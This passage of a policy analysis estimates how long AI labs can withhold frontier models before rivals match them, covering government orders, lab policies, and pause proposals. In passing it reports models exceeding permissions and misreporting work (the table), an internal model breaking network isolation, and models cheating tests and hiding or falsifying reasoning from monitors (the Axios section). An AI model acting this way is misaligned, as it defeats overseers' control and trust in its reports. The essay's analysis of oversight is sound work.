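The last column compares each case with the middle estimate, which is that rivals catch up five months after a model becomes usable. That estimate is based on releases since 2024, so it was unlikely to fit the two cases from 2022.

| Withheld model | Earliest known date | First comparable model from a rival | What "comparable" rests on | Lab's own release | Stated reason for waiting | Five-month baseline |
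|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | Announced 18 May 2021 | ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Both general chatbots; no shared test | Bard, 21 Mar 2023 | Mistakes could harm Google's reputation | Too short by over 13 months |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | In existence by about May 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | An employee's claim | 14 Mar 2023 | Safety research first; avoid speeding up AI progress | Too short by about a month |
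| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | Announced 19 Jul 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 Nov 2025 | Five of the same six problems | No clear date | Research experiment | About right |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | In use 24 Feb 2026; announced 7 Apr | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | AISI's network test; successor's ECI score | Successor Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | Risk of cyberattacks | Too long by three months; for programming, perhaps six weeks too short |
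| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Shelved 28 Sep 2026 | Fable 5.2, by 11 Nov 2026 | ECI score of GPT-6.2 Astra | Successor GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | Exceeded its permissions; reported its work inaccurately | Probably too long by seven weeks or more |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced 30 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 13 Oct 2026 | Further testing | Too long; a rival was already level |
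| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Announced late Oct 2026 | Opus 5.5 (within a point), Sep 2026; Fable 5.2, by 11 Nov | Index of nine tests; ECI record | Within weeks | Cybersecurity partners first | Too long |

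## When rivals hold back as well

The five-month estimate assumes that the leader's nearest rival will sell a comparable model once it has one. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding models back, and by November people at both companies were debating whether to stop selling their best models altogether. If the nearest rival also withholds its model, customers have to wait until another lab builds a comparable one and sells it.

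### The nearest willing rival

Suppose a rival finishes a comparable model T months after the leader and takes r months to put it on sale. The withholding window is then:

W = the smallest value of T + r among the rivals that will sell

A lab that refuses to sell drops out of the calculation. A lab that only delays stays in, with a later date.

GPT-5 is a good example because we know when each major lab matched it. Suppose OpenAI had withheld GPT-5 and everything after it, with a usual release lag of two months, as in the baseline. The table removes one rival at a time and keeps the others' actual release dates.

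| Labs that wait | First lab to sell a match | Days after GPT-5's normal release | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google | 103 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI and Google | Anthropic | 182 | 8.0 |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | xAI | 194 | 8.4 |
| Those three and xAI | Meta | 244 | 10.0 |
| Those four and Meta | Moonshot (open-weight) | 256 | 10.4 |

The second row overstates OpenAI's gain because it ignores Claude Opus 4.5's near miss. Google's restraint alone would have gained OpenAI about a week. If Anthropic also held back, the window would grow by three months. xAI's restraint would add another seven weeks, and Meta's another 12 days. After that, no closed lab could lengthen the window by holding back, because an open-weight model would be on sale.

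Something like this happened on a small scale in 2025, when OpenAI and Google both held back their olympiad models and customers had to wait for DeepSeek's open-weight model.

Several labs are unlikely to all wait by coincidence. If each of the four closed rivals in the table had an even chance of waiting and decided independently, all four would wait only one time in 16. A long window requires either something that affects them all, such as a government order, or an agreement between them.

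### Government orders and reviews

In June 2026 the US government held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

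Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. The company had an interest in playing the problem down. It also warned that applying the same standard to every frontier lab would essentially halt new releases.

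Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that the White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Mythos 5 soon became available again on a limited basis, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress.

Customers lost less than they might have, since they could still buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI. But the order went further than ordinary withholding because it also took the model away from some of the people at Anthropic who would have used it for research. It did not bind Chinese labs. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Those results are hard to reconcile with AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month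 lag, and may reflect easier tests.

By then the government had begun to set up a regular review. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation" with heavy regulation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but creates classified tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA) and a period of government review before release. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

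If the review adds a full month to every closed lab's release lag, the baseline window grows from five months to six, because the rival finishes its model on the same day as before but sells it a month later. The leader's normal release also moves back by a month, so it still gains three extra months by withholding. A lab that runs its own tests during the review would lose less than a month.

The review would not cover open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In the GPT-5 example, Moonshot's model arrives about five months after Google's. The exemption would therefore determine how long the leader could wait only if reviews delayed the closed labs by at least about five months or blocked their releases outright. It is hard to say how likely this is, because the government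 finalised the framework in August but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government could also act against open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones. Critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks say such scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition, and those companies do have an incentive to seek that protection. Rules that kept American hosts from serving open-weight models would weaken the last limit on how long closed labs can withhold their best models, at least for customers in the United States, though anyone who had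 already downloaded the weights would still have them.

### Company rules that depend on the lead

Labs also have their own rules about when to stop, some of which depend on what rivals do. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, the company need not pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and then announce the adjustment. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that Google's adoption of the protections might depend on whether other labs adopted similar ones.

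Each rule makes sense for a single company, because a lab that stops while its rivals continue gives up its position and may not make anyone safer. But together, the rules make it easy for joint waiting to break down. One careless release by a lab outside the top three could give OpenAI grounds to loosen its safeguards, which could in turn give Google a reason not to tighten its own. In a close race, Anthropic will also rarely have the kind of lead that would oblige it to pause.

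Another difficulty with Anthropic's rule is that the company can't see its rivals' unreleased models. If it judged its lead by what rivals were selling, it would overestimate that lead whenever they were withholding something better, and would pause more readily than intended.

Pausing development also sets a lab back more than withholding a finished model does. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). At 14 ECI points a year, 11 days of progress amounts to less than half a point. A lab can pause for that long on its own without losing much ground, but a pause of several months would use up a typical lead.

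### Proposals to slow down together

Because a long pause hurts a lab that pauses alone, some researchers and executives have asked for joint pauses. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back without a formal agreement to slow down, and compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag. He also listed less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut spending before going public. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry standards body in July, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September.

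OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most concrete proposal in November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that labs commit not to exceed an agreed level of capability until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better, and labs usually report its logarithm.

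On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to solve many open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the newer model about 47%. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

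A shared limit needs a measurement that works for every lab, and perplexity isn't one yet. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one lab splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and another into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, and the second lab appears to break a limit of 0.68. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the labs would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

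Perplexity also misses progress made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 29 points over the same period. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that improvement. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes using other measurements too.

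Even with a good measure, someone would have to check that labs were telling the truth about models nobody else can use. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this when a lab cooperates. To check a joint limit, outsiders would need similar access to every participating lab, and the access would probably have to be continuous, since a lab could exceed the limit between visits.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact to withhold new models could look like such an agreement. Common safety standards are easier to defend, especially if each lab still decides for itself when to release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that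 create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A legal requirement to wait would avoid the antitrust problem because labs would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rival labs, especially Anthropic as a listed company, and open-weight developers would accept a cap. If only the closed labs in the GPT-5 example stopped at some level, an open-weight model would reach it about ten months after the first of them did. The participants would then have to abandon the cap or let others overtake them. An agreement not to sell could last longer, because the participants would keep improving their models internally and could respond to any open-weight release with something better. But such an agreement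 would be worse for safety than a pause if the main danger comes from building and using the models.

### The debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Mills reported for Axios on 24 November that people inside both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new models entirely. They worry that the models have become hard to control in tests. According to her sources, training that rewards models for passing tests also makes them better at cheating on those tests, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

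As a compromise, labs could give customers limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes this as an alternative to releasing a model's full capabilities. Limited access would keep some revenue coming in but make it harder for outside researchers to measure the underlying model's capabilities.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to unwire.hk, these include isolating frontier training environments from the internet and assessing risks at several stages of development. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

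More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and neither published reply disputes that the debate exists. But the sources are unnamed, so readers can't tell how many have used the models themselves or have any say over releases. Employees who fear that executives will put profit first may also have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who are content. The account is good evidence that people at both labs take the idea of internal-only models seriously, but much weaker evidence that either company will adopt it.

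If OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld their best models, how long they could wait would depend on Google. In the GPT-5 example, Anthropic's restraint would have given OpenAI no extra time unless Google had waited too.

### What public scores would miss

If all the leading labs withheld their best models, public rankings could show open-weight models catching up while they were actually falling further behind. Suppose the labs' internal models improve by 28 ECI points a year, which is twice the recent public rate, and that this doubling is roughly the speed-up METR found at Anthropic. Open-weight models start 8 points behind and improve by 14 points a year. The leading labs start with their best models on sale, but after that they release only models good enough to stay a point ahead of the open-weight ones.

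| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading labs' best internal model | 0 | 28 |
| Leading labs' best product | 0 | 7 |
| Best open-weight model | −8 | 6 |
| Gap in public scores | 8 | 1 |
| Actual gap | 8 | 22 |

The gap between the leading labs and open-weight developers would have nearly tripled, to about 19 months of progress at the open-weight developers' pace, even though the public scores would make it look almost closed. The leading labs would also seem close to one another, however far apart their internal models were.

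Public scores in late 2026 don't fit this scenario, because the best models on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have kept improving quickly. The labs' unreleased models could still be pulling further ahead of the ones they sell. OpenAI's perplexity graph includes its next internal model, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2.

He suggests that labs publish their perplexity scores even if nobody can yet compare them across companies. Outsiders could detect this kind of withholding by comparing a lab's released models with its own unreleased ones. A change in how the lab splits text into tokens could distort the trend, as may have happened between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. To learn which lab was ahead, outsiders would still need access like METR's at more than one lab.

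### What labs must disclose about internal use

Current law requires much less than this. California's frontier AI law makes the largest developers publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use and send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months. It requires a public report on a model when the developer releases it, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one. The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap because its duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market.

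The voluntary federal review has the same weakness, because the government gets access before a release. A lab could consult the government about a model it never planned to sell, but the order doesn't require it to.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September addresses the problem more directly, because it calls for them to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training as well as after release, and to have an outside auditor assess that monitoring. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the accord creates no legal duty or penalties and does not specify in detail what an auditor must test. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials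 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

An auditor could learn how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its products, but the public would know only if someone published the finding. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that a public promise might let the FTC punish a company that breaks it, though the accord doesn't make clear when and how the government could intervene.

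State law may go further. Axios reports that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings. OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. If such tests covered internal models, they would eventually show a growing gap, but rivals have matched most record-setting models since 2024 in less than six months.
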